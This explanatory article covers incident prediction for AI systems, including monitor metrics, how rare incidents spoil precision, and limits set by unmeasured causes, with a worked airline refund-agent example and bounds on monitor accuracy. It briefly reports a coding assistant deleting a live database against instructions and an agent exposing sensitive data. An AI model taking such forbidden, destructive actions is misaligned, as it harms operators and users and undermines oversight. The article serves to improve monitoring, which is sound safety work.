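# Incident prediction for AI systems and the limit set by causes that are not measured

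## What it means to predict an AI incident

Incident prediction means trying to tell in advance that an AI system will cause harm or fail. The system may be a chatbot, a program that scores loan applications, or an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task step by step and calls other software, such as a search engine or a booking database. Most of the methods come from computer engineering, where engineers have long forecast crashes from memory use and error logs. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012) describes one such method from 1990, and much of its vocabulary carries over to AI.

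An AI incident, taken broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or fails in a way its operator must respond to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If an engineer had blocked the deletion at the last moment, the event would have been a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official definitions disagree on whether near misses count. It also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect theirs. This gap hampers prediction, because near misses provide examples to learn from without anyone being harmed.

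A predictor is a model or rule that turns recorded inputs into a risk score before anyone knows the outcome. A monitor is a predictor that works while the system runs. It can use only its measured inputs, which are whatever logs, performance figures, metadata or internal model activations are available when it must produce a score. The horizon is the period ahead that the score covers. Lead time is the gap between the first alert and the failure. A monitor with a horizon of 24 hours may still give its first alert ten minutes before a crash, which may be too little time to act. The base rate is the share of cases that end in an incident, and it matters as much as the quality of the monitor.

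Prediction is easy to confuse with detection and diagnosis because the same team often does all three with the same data. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A warning before the exposure began would have been a prediction. Catching it after two hours was late detection. Working out why the agent did it is diagnosis, which comes too late for that incident but may prevent the next. Whether an observation counts as detection or prediction depends on the event in question. Salfner's example is a memory leak, a bug that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs, so free memory shrinks over time. An engineer who notices the shrinkage has detected a fault and can predict a crash.

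Detection gets far more research than prediction. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models*, reviewed work on AI for running large software systems and found few attempts to predict failures with language models. They attribute this to many failures having no clear precursors, so predictors either cover a narrow range of faults or miss many failures. Detection is also incomplete. In a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the production incidents studied in generative-AI cloud services. A monitor that misses an incident already under way is unlikely to have predicted it.

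### Three scales

The smallest unit to forecast is a single run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A monitor scores the run's prefix, the part that has already happened, while there is still time to intervene.

A deployed service is the same agent or model serving thousands of people over weeks or months. Zhang and colleagues describe three standard kinds of input available to its engineers. Metrics are regular measurements such as processor load or network delay, logs are records of individual events, and traces record one request's path through all the services that handle it.

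At the widest scale, covering all AI systems in use, forecasters use incident reports and press coverage to predict the number or rate of incidents. Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) show why exposure matters in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, using 479 events from December 2017 to November 2019 in which four companies' self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. Forecasts of this kind are established practice in epidemiology and aviation, but Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety nascent.

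| | One run | One deployed service | All systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | The task, the steps so far, tool calls and replies, the model's confidence or activations | Metrics, logs, traces, user complaints, version changes | Incident reports, press coverage, usage figures |
| Outcome predicted | This run will fail or take a forbidden action | The service will break down or get worse in the coming hours or days | The number and kind of incidents in the coming months or years |
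| Who acts | The software around the agent, or a person supervising it | On-call engineers and the team that owns the service | Regulators, and companies planning safeguards |

A fault that spoils one refund in five hundred can be invisible in each run and still appear on the service's dashboard as a rise in complaints. But operators can't use the dashboard to predict which customer the fault will affect next.

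### From records to response

The pipeline is similar at every scale. For example, an airline might use an AI agent to rebook flights and issue refunds, and a monitor to stop a run before a wrong refund goes out.

Predicting an incident first requires recording what the system does, which is more expensive than one might expect. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank that uses AI agents to sign up clients. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and even if the bank is willing to pay, the data is spread among companies that do not share it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes similar complaints about logging from workshops with government and outside experts.

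Engineers then turn the records into features, which are numbers that a model can use. For the airline, these might be how many tool calls have failed, how often the agent has repeated a step, and how long the customer has waited. Salfner counts up to 4,200 variables on a single node of a computer system, far too many to try in every combination, so experts or statistical filters have to choose among them. The predictor can't use whatever they leave out, even though it was recorded.

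Each past run also needs a label, failed or succeeded. Rao and colleagues report that in live systems the true outcome often arrives late, is expensive to establish or never arrives. A customer may notice the wrong refund a month later, or not at all. Labels can also be wrong. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test that simulates this sort of customer desk. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' ratings of their own confidence looked markedly better, because the faulty tasks had marked correct, confident answers as wrong and made the agents appear overconfident.

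The predictor is trained on labelled past data. One method in Salfner's lecture trains one model on error sequences that led to failures and another on sequences that did not, then checks which model fits the latest sequence better. The output is usually a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold stops more wrong refunds but also interrupts more good runs. Training can't settle this choice, because the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the airline.

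An alert is useful only if it leads to action. Pan and colleagues want the response to grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging, through a pause or a request for human confirmation, to blocking the action or isolating the system. Salfner adds that when a team cannot prevent an outage, it can shorten it by using the warning to prepare the repair. He also warns that frequent wrong predictions can make a system less available because they lead to needless restarts or failovers. A participant in one of the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly.

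### How to score a predictor

At a fixed threshold, recall is the share of failures that triggered an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that were followed by a failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful cases that triggered an alert. Because precision and the false-alarm rate divide by different totals, far fewer than 95% of alerts may be correct even when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

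Two other measures do not require a fixed threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is precision averaged over all levels of recall. An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.10 is no better than chance if a tenth of runs fail, but a hundred times better than chance if one in a thousand fails.

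Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the runs that a monitor gives a 20% risk should fail. A monitor that gives every run the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one run from another.

Real systems show a milder form of the same split. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to separate successes from failures, measured by AUROC, generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Because the agents gave these ratings after the run, they are not predictions in the strict sense, and a monitor with access to only the first half of a run has less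 information.

### Why rare incidents spoil good monitors

Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in an incident, and a monitor catches 90% of incidents with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 end in an incident, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 runs without an incident, which adds 4,995 false alarms. About 1.8% of its alerts (90 of 5,085) are correct.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

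precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the same monitor, only the base rate changes from row to row below.

| Base rate | Share of alerts that are right | Alerts per incident caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 56.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 556.5 |

A monitor can therefore do well on a benchmark where half the runs fail and be almost unusable in a service where hardly any do, even if it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones equally well in both. As a yes-or-no alarm, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.925, counting ties as half, but its AUPRC is about 0.016 at one incident per 1,000 runs. A buyer who saw only the AUROC would overestimate how useful the monitor would be in such a service.

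An alert still raises the risk of an incident from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 56, and a run without one has a risk of about 1 in 9,500. Whether the alerts are useful depends on the response to them. Extra logging on 5% of runs takes few resources, but 56 human reviews for each incident caught may take a lot of time. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

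Cybersecurity has had this problem for years. Its analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% of staff in security operations centres suffering burnout. One remedy is to check in stages. The AI developer Anthropic runs a light check on all traffic to its models and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Staging can also raise precision. If a second check with the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate looked only at the flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 24% of the final alerts would be right, but recall would fall to 81%. The errors are unlikely to be independent if both checks use the same log.

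### A cause outside the log

Suppose the airline's agent looks up fares through a tool that another company runs, and that company changes the tool so that prices no longer include taxes. The tool's replies keep the same fields and format, and no error appears. The agent's log records a fare of $412, with nothing to show that taxes are missing. The agent calculates the refund from that fare, and the customer gets too little.

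A run from before the change and a run from after it can have the same request, the same steps and the same plausible fare, though only one refund is correct. The dates differ, but until complaints come in, they don't help the monitor predict which refund is wrong, so it has no basis for scoring the runs differently. A larger model or a million more runs from before the change would not help. The change in the tool is an unmeasured cause, meaning that it alters the chance of an incident and nobody can infer it from the measured inputs. Such causes set an information ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could reach with those inputs, even with unlimited data.

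Some changes in a tool produce signs that a monitor can detect. Pan and colleagues name a changed tool schema, the agreed format of requests and replies, among the things that can undermine an otherwise capable model. They also list signs of tool trouble, such as a spike in tool errors or runs that take more steps than usual. The fare change produces neither of these signs. An agent's surroundings could plausibly change after testing, since Rabanser and colleagues treat migrated databases, changed formats and updated tool libraries as ordinary conditions for a deployed agent. Participants in the NIST workshops said they had no visibility into what outside applications would do with their data.

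Whether a cause is unmeasured depends on the inputs a monitor receives. The company that runs the fare tool knows when it made the change and may have announced it in a release note. If the airline fed those notes to its monitor, the change would be a measured input.

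## Why a missing cause limits even the best predictor

The airline's fare tool can illustrate how much an unmeasured cause can limit prediction. Suppose the company that runs the tool is testing its change on a random tenth of requests, so nothing in the airline's log, including the date, shows which runs got the new version. Half of the runs with the new version end in a wrong refund. With the old version, the risk depends on whether the agent has a long context, meaning that it is working with a lot of text from the conversation and its own earlier steps. The log does record context length. One run in five has a long context, regardless of the tool's version. With the old version, 10% of long-context runs and 2% of the others end in a wrong refund.

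Out of 10,000 runs, this gives:

| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, long context | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| New version, short context | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Old version, long context | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Old version, short context | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 824 | 8.24% |

A monitor that receives only the context length can't distinguish the 200 long-context runs with the new version from the 1,800 with the old one. Those 2,000 runs produce 280 failures (14%), while the 8,000 short-context runs produce 544 (6.8%).

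### The best possible forecast

Those two percentages are the best forecasts anyone can make from the context length alone. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain why by looking at cases that are "observationally identical", meaning that they have the same value on every measured input. A predictor has to give all such cases the same score. Suppose a share p of them fail and the predictor gives each one a risk of q. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is

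(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The predictor determines only q, and the best forecast is q = p, where p is P(failure | X), the probability of failure among runs with the same measured inputs X. Ranking runs by p also gives the highest AUROC that any score computed from X can reach.

Lundberg and colleagues call the average of (q − p)² over all runs learning error, and the average of p(1 − p) irreducible error. Learning error comes from having too few examples or the wrong sort of model. Irreducible error depends only on the task, meaning the outcome to predict and the inputs available, so a team can lower it only by changing the task. It sets the lowest error, and so the best score, that any predictor can reach on that task.

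### What it costs not to know

Let Y be the outcome, X the context length and U the version of the tool. The irreducible error of a monitor that sees only X is E[Var(Y | X)]. Here Var(Y | X) is the variance of the outcome among runs with the same context length, and E averages it over all runs. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, splits this error in two:

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Var(Y | X, U)] + E[Var(E[Y | X, U] | X)]

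E[Var(Y | X, U)] is the error that would remain if the monitor also received the tool's version as an input. E[Var(E[Y | X, U] | X)] is the error added by leaving the version out. The inner part, E[Y | X, U], is the failure rate for a given context length and version, so the added error measures how much the true risk varies among runs with the same context length. It is zero if the version does not affect the risk, or if X determines the version.

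In the example, a long-context run has a 50% risk one time in ten and a 10% risk otherwise, so the variance of its risk is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.10)² = 0.0144. For short contexts, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.02)² = 0.0207. Weighting these by 20% and 80% shows that not knowing the version adds 0.0195 to the expected squared error. If the version were known, the remaining error would be the weighted average of p(1 − p) over the four groups in the table, which is 0.0553. The total is 0.0748, which equals the weighted average of p(1 − p) for the forecasts of 14% and 6.8%.

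A predictor that predicted the base rate of 8.24% for every run would have an error of 0.0756, which equals the variance of the outcome. The share of this error that a better predictor removes is the share of the variance it explains.

| What the predictor sees | Squared error | Variance explained | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0756 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Context length | 0.0748 | 1.1% | 0.58 |
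| Context length and tool version | 0.0553 | 27% | 0.84 |

If the airline flags every long-context run, it raises 2,000 alerts, of which 14% are right, and catches 34% of the failures. If it could flag every run that got the new version, it would raise 1,000 alerts, of which half would be right, and catch 61% of the failures.

Knowing the version still leaves 73% of the variance unexplained. Much of this comes from the runs that got the new version. The monitor would assign each of them a 50% risk, but it couldn't predict which ones will fail.

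### Why calibration does not reveal the gap

The monitor that uses only context length is perfectly calibrated, because its two forecasts equal the actual failure rates of the two groups. On a plot of predicted against observed risk, every point would fall on the diagonal, both for this monitor and for one that also uses the tool's version.

Calibration checks only averages. The group with a 14% forecast contains 200 runs at 50% risk and 1,800 runs at 10%, which average 14%. The forecast is too low for the first set and too high for the second, but only someone who could sort the runs by version would see this. Adjusting the monitor's scores to match observed frequencies, the usual fix for poor calibration, would change nothing because they already match.

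A low AUROC, such as 0.58, could come from a missing cause or from a badly trained model that makes poor use of good inputs. To tell which, a team would need to use other methods to estimate the highest AUROC that any model could reach with the same inputs.

### When another input can stand in for the cause

A monitor can recover part of the loss if one of its inputs is correlated with the missing cause. Suppose the new version of the fare tool runs on slower servers. The airline's log records how long each reply took, and replies are slow in 80% of the runs that got the new version and in 10% of the others. The delay does no harm itself, but it is a proxy for the missing cause, meaning an input that carries information about it.

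This proxy recovers only 31% of the predictive power lost by not measuring the cause, even though it looks like a good one. Because the old version is nine times as common, 900 of the 1,700 slow runs have nothing wrong with their tool, so the monitor can assign a slow run a risk of only about 25%. With context length and slow replies together, the best monitor explains 9% of the variance and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. In this example, the share recovered equals the square of the correlation between the proxy and the cause (0.56² = 0.31), so a moderate correlation recovers rather little.

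A proxy also has to provide information that the monitor's other inputs do not. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about unmeasured features, which they write reduce accuracy to the extent that they are independent of the measured ones and matter in many cases. Context length gives no information about the tool's version because the two are independent. If the company had tried its change mainly on long conversations, a monitor could have used context length to predict some of the effect, even if no one knew that the tool had changed.

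A study from fluid mechanics shows how inputs can overlap. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting*, trained neural networks to predict the friction that a simulated turbulent flow would exert on a channel wall a moment later. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the error was 0.21 for a network given the flow's speed close to the wall, 0.83 for one given only the speed in the middle of the channel, and again 0.21 for one given both. The speed in the middle carried a little information about the friction, but the measurement near the wall already contained it.

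Inputs can also be useful only in combination. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán built an artificial system in which the outcome depends on the product of two variables. A network given either variable alone predicted poorly, while one given both did much better. An engineer who tests candidate inputs for a monitor one at a time could discard both inputs in such a pair.

### More data and larger models

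More data reduces learning error but not irreducible error. In the airline's case, almost no learning error is left to remove. A monitor that counts failures among 10,000 labelled runs will estimate the two rates closely enough that its learning error is about 0.00002, compared with an irreducible error of 0.0748.

A larger model does no better, because context length takes only two values in this example and a model with no other input can produce at most two different scores. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán state the general result in terms of information theory. The lowest error any model can reach depends on how much information its inputs carry about the outcome, and a more complex model can't go below that level. They use the term "causality leak" for the information that unobserved variables hold about the outcome.

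Real logs are far richer than one yes-or-no input, so a larger model may well find patterns in them that a smaller one misses. This reduces learning error and brings the score closer to the ceiling, but it doesn't raise the ceiling. Only a new or more precise input can do that. Lundberg and colleagues warn, however, that each new input multiplies the number of possible combinations, so the same number of examples has to cover more of them and learning error may rise. A team that adds 500 fields to its log may see its monitor get worse at first, even though the ceiling is now higher.

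### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-documented search for such a limit comes from social science. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked how well anyone could predict what happens to a family by the time a child is 15. They used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, including interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and tests and measurements of the children taken at home. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to age 9.

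The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss by a parent or other main caregiver, and that caregiver's participation in job training. Participants received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers held back the answers and scored every team the same way, so low accuracy would be hard to blame on one researcher's choice of method. 160 teams made valid submissions, many using machine-learning methods.

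None of the submissions predicted well. The score was R² on the held-back families, which is the share of variance explained compared with predicting the training-data average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark did nearly as well as the best submissions and beat many of the others. It used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself or a close equivalent at age 9.

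The low R² values for the three yes-or-no outcomes need careful interpretation. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is difficult to compare across outcomes with different base rates, and the base rates in the training data ranged from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training. A model with a small R² can also produce a fairly useful ranking. For example, the airline's monitor with slow replies explains only 9% of the variance but has an AUROC of 0.75.

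The best of 160 scores shows only that the limit on accuracy with this data is at least that high, but Salganik and colleagues found some signs that it was not much higher. The submissions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, and combining them brought no substantial improvement. Prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so nearly all the teams predicted poorly for the same children. One would expect these results if the data held little more useful information.

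But we would also expect this result if every team had too few examples. The training set had only 2,121 families for 12,942 variables. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate. The teams may therefore have shared a large learning error as well as a low limit on accuracy, and we can't separate the two using the Challenge's results.

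Matthew Salganik, who led the project, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that going from four variables to about 13,000 had helped so little that he doubted "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a big difference. He was much less sure about the effect of adding families, and said of having a million times more, "who knows?" His co-organiser Sara McLanahan, quoted by Princeton University (2020), thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables, and that it was too early to tell which.

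### What the interviews found

Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. They concentrated on school grades, where the best model had an R² of 0.19, and picked many children who had done much better or worse than that model predicted. They held 114 interviews with 73 people. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error.

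Some causes could not be measured because they arose after the data used for prediction had been collected. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The study happened to record his grades that term. He averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and his grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs again.

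Other causes were present early enough to use in the prediction, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school district. The survey did not record this help. The model predicted an average of 3.04 for Lola, and her actual average was 3.75.

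In other cases the survey had measured the cause too coarsely. When Hennessey was asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. On this question, the model's data for her was the same as for every other child who chose that answer. It predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25.

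All three have counterparts in the airline's log. The fare tool might change after the monitor has scored the run. The company might have published a release note that the airline never collected. Or the log might round reply times to the nearest second and erase the small delay that would have revealed the new version. Each leaves the monitor with an unmeasured cause. The airline can fix the last two by collecting release notes and storing reply times more precisely, but it can't log a change that hasn't happened yet.

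Interviews like these can identify possible causes but are a poor way to judge how much each one matters. In hindsight, people can find an explanation for bad grades in almost any life, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that the events may have caused the outcomes. They don't estimate how much of the total error each source accounts for, and they didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. Most of what the survey missed was specific to individual children, so a few well-chosen inputs seem unlikely to raise the limit on accuracy by much.

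The R² of 0.2 can't be assumed to hold for AI systems. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be the norm for life outcomes predicted from long-running surveys, but they name two likely exceptions: predictions only a day or so ahead, and outcomes whose past values are a good guide to their future values. Many forecasts about AI systems look ahead by minutes or hours, and a busy service produces far more cases than a survey can follow. The error still divides into the same two parts, because the division is a mathematical identity, but the sizes of the parts have to be measured in each system.

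### The objection that no final limit can be known

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which is inherent randomness. Better inputs, better measurement of the outcome or a better model could in principle remove epistemic error, but nothing can remove aleatoric error. On this view, most of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible could be epistemic, since it comes from facts that somebody could have recorded.

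Yan and Rahal also argue that the final limit on an outcome's predictability can't be measured. Measuring it would require removing all the epistemic error and seeing what was left, but nobody can tell when all of it is gone, because nobody knows what data will become available or how capable future models will be. They think this matters in practice, because people who conclude that an outcome is unpredictable may give up on interventions that better predictions would have made possible.

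In the airline example, 99% of the variance is irreducible when the monitor receives only the context length, and 73% when it also receives the tool's version. Suppose the new version causes a wrong refund only on tickets with refundable taxes, these make up half of all tickets, and the log omits the ticket type. If the monitor also received the ticket type, it could predict exactly which runs with the new version would fail, and the irreducible share would drop to 40%. The runs and their outcomes are the same throughout. At no stage could the airline have told from its data whether the remaining error was due to chance or to another missing cause.

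The objection is a weak criticism of the mathematics, though. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a task, count the inputs as part of the task, and say that changing the task can lower the error. Yan and Rahal themselves note that a standard textbook uses "irreducible" for error that nobody can eliminate given current models and information. The problem is that readers can easily take the word to mean that the error can never be reduced.

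Researchers disagree about how much new data will help. Yan and Rahal say that administrative records and essays written by children are beginning to allow high accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues reply, in effect, that records held by governments and companies may offer many more cases and variables and still be less useful for prediction than a survey designed for the purpose. The Challenge can't settle this. Its teams gained little from thousands of extra variables, but those variables all came from one survey, and the teams had few families from which to learn how to use them.

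Despite the objection, a ceiling still holds for stated inputs. No monitor that uses only context length can exceed an AUROC of 0.58 on the airline's runs, and no later measurement will make that false. The statement must specify the inputs, the outcome and the population of runs. For example, if the company widened its trial from a tenth of requests to a fifth, the ceiling for the same input would fall to about 0.55, because more of the failures would be unrelated to context length.

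Calling the wrong refunds "unpredictable" without naming the inputs is a much stronger claim, and the airline has no evidence for it. Adding the tool's version to the monitor's inputs would raise the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.84.

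## When a warning cannot come in time

Suppose the company that runs the fare tool agrees to put a version number in every reply. The airline's log then includes the missing cause, but only from the moment the reply arrives. A refund run has five steps: the agent reads the customer's message, finds the booking, checks the ticket rules, asks the tool for the fare and pays the refund. The version number appears at step four. A monitor that scores the run after step two can use only the context length, so its best possible AUROC is still 0.58.

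After step two, a run that will fail can look identical to one that will succeed, and no monitor can distinguish them. This is true whether the company picks a version when it receives each request or assigned every customer a version last week.

### A bound for any monitor

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states a limit that covers every monitor reading a single record of a run, however capable the monitor is. It is a classical result from statistics, which Xu applies to monitors built from large language models. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The bound is

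balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the inputs of failing cases differ from those of successful ones. Any set of possible inputs, such as all long contexts, contains some share of the failures and some share of the successes. TV is the largest difference between these two shares across all such sets. It is 0 if failures and successes have the same mix of inputs, and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

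The bound holds because a monitor flags a set of inputs, and its recall minus its false-alarm rate is the difference between that set's probability among failures and among successes, which can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half of this difference. A monitor reaches the bound if it flags exactly the inputs that are more common among failures than among successes.

In the airline's case, 280 of the 824 failures (34.0%) and 1,720 of the 9,176 successes (18.7%) have a long context. TV is therefore 0.152 before step four, and no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 0.576 until then. The version number arrives at step four, after which only the payment step is left. The best rule is then to flag every run except those with the old version and a short context. This catches 82.5% of the failures and interrupts 23.1% of the successes, so TV rises to 0.594 and the limit on balanced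 accuracy to 0.797.

TV can't fall as a run goes on, because a monitor can ignore the latest step. The limit therefore rises or stays the same as the time left to act shrinks, and a team that wants earlier alerts may have to accept a lower limit.

The bound assumes nothing about how the monitor works, but it has two practical weaknesses. First, balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which suits few operators. Second, the bound can be loose at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the airline can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 5%, the bound allows a recall of up to 20% before step four, but the best monitor reaches only 9%, by flagging 27% of the long-context runs at random.

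The other weakness is that we have to know TV. In this example we can count it from two groups of runs. But real logs contain free text, so hardly any two are identical, and directly comparing a sample of failures with a sample of successes would give a TV of 1 even if the failures were pure chance.

### A ceiling for AUPRC

Balanced accuracy is a poor guide when incidents are rare. In the first version of *PrefixGuard* (May 2026), a paper on a monitor for agents, Huang, Hu and colleagues instead derived a ceiling for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The monitor's warning targets are the prefixes that a failing run reaches shortly before it ends, and it should score these above all others.

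The derivation assumes that a share p of the targets shows evidence of the coming failure. The other targets have the same distribution of inputs as non-targets, so a predictor cannot tell them from non-targets. The base rate r is the share of all prefixes that are targets.

Let s be recall and f the false-alarm rate at some threshold, both counted over prefixes. The monitor flags hidden targets exactly as often as non-targets. If it flags a share e of the targets with evidence, then

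s = p × e + (1 − p) × f

The earlier formula for precision, with r now the base rate and s the recall, becomes

r s / (r s + (1 − r) f)

Precision falls as f grows, so the best monitor reaches each level of recall with the smallest possible f. Up to s = p, it can flag only targets with evidence and keep f at 0, which gives a precision of 1. After that, e is already 1 and can't go higher, so the first equation gives f = (s − p)/(1 − p). With this f, precision is

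r s (1 − p) / (r s (1 − p) + (1 − r)(s − p))

In the average that gives the AUPRC, recall from 0 to p contributes p. For the remainder, writing u = s − p turns the integral into

r(1 − p) × ∫ (u + p) / ((1 − pr)u + rp(1 − p)) du, from u = 0 to u = 1 − p

The fraction splits into a constant, whose integral is the second term of the result, and a multiple of 1/((1 − pr)u + rp(1 − p)), whose integral is a logarithm. The result is

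AUPRC ≤ p + r(1 − p)² / (1 − pr) + [r p (1 − p)(1 − r) / (1 − pr)²] × ln(1/(pr))

For r = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.600, 0.017 and 0.069, so the ceiling is about 0.69. This is higher than the 0.64 obtained by assuming a precision of 1 over the first 60% of recall and 0.1 over the rest, because the targets the monitor has already identified still count towards precision when it starts guessing.

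| Share of targets with evidence (p) | Ceiling if 1 prefix in 100 is a target | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The horizon affects the ceiling because it determines which prefixes are targets. In the test data that Huang and colleagues took from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, 8.7% of prefixes were within three steps of the end of a failed run, and 43% came from a failed run at any stage. If p stayed at 0.6, extending the horizon from three steps to the whole run would raise the ceiling from 0.68 to 0.84, even though the evidence had not improved. But p would probably fall, since early prefixes contain less evidence.

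A monitor can reach the ceiling only if the evidence is conclusive, meaning that it never appears in a non-target, and real evidence is often only suggestive. For example, short contexts make up 66% of the airline's failures and 81% of its successes, so we can treat at most 81% of the failures (0.66/0.81) as looking just like successes, which leaves p = 0.19. With the airline's base rate, the formula then gives a ceiling of 0.29. This ceiling is correct but not very informative, because many successful runs also have long contexts and the best AUPRC any monitor can reach from context length is 0.11.

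A three-step horizon also labels a prefix from early in a failing run as a non-target, even if the agent has already made the fatal mistake. A monitor that flags the mistake straight away therefore loses precision.

### The formula does not give p

Huang and colleagues warn that the formula calculates a ceiling from an assumed p and does not estimate the true p. At a base rate of 0.1, for example, an AUPRC of 0.42 could come from an ideal monitor when 30% of targets show evidence, or from a mediocre one when 90% do. Solving the formula for p gives only the smallest value compatible with the score, and this bound holds exactly only with unlimited test data.

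Huang and colleagues found a wide gap on τ²-Bench between the smallest share compatible with their monitor's score, 0.62, and a separate statistical estimate of p, 0.97. They don't certify either number as the true share, and they found that the separate method gives higher values if it includes many early prefixes, which are easy to distinguish from late ones. Their project page is less careful, describing the ceiling as an estimate made by grouping prefixes with comparable evidence, although the proof takes p as known.

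The current version of the paper, revised on 25 September 2026, leaves out the ceiling. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which doesn't use the monitor's results and which anyone can check from the steps above. But a team that wants to use the ceiling needs its own way of finding p.

### When a failure counts as predictable

Control engineers have a stricter notion of a timely warning. They model a machine as a discrete-event system, which moves between a limited number of states through separate events, only some of which an observer can record. Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, gave the standard definition of a predictable fault, which *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (2013) restates in symbols. In words, a fault is predictable if there is a number n such that

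- every fault-free sequence of events w that a fault could follow immediately has a prefix t, and
- for every fault-free sequence u that looks the same as t to the observer, every continuation of u with at least n events contains a fault.

At some point before each fault, every sequence of events consistent with the observer's record must lead to a fault within n events. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) equivalently requires that the alarm never miss a fault and sound only when a fault is bound to follow.

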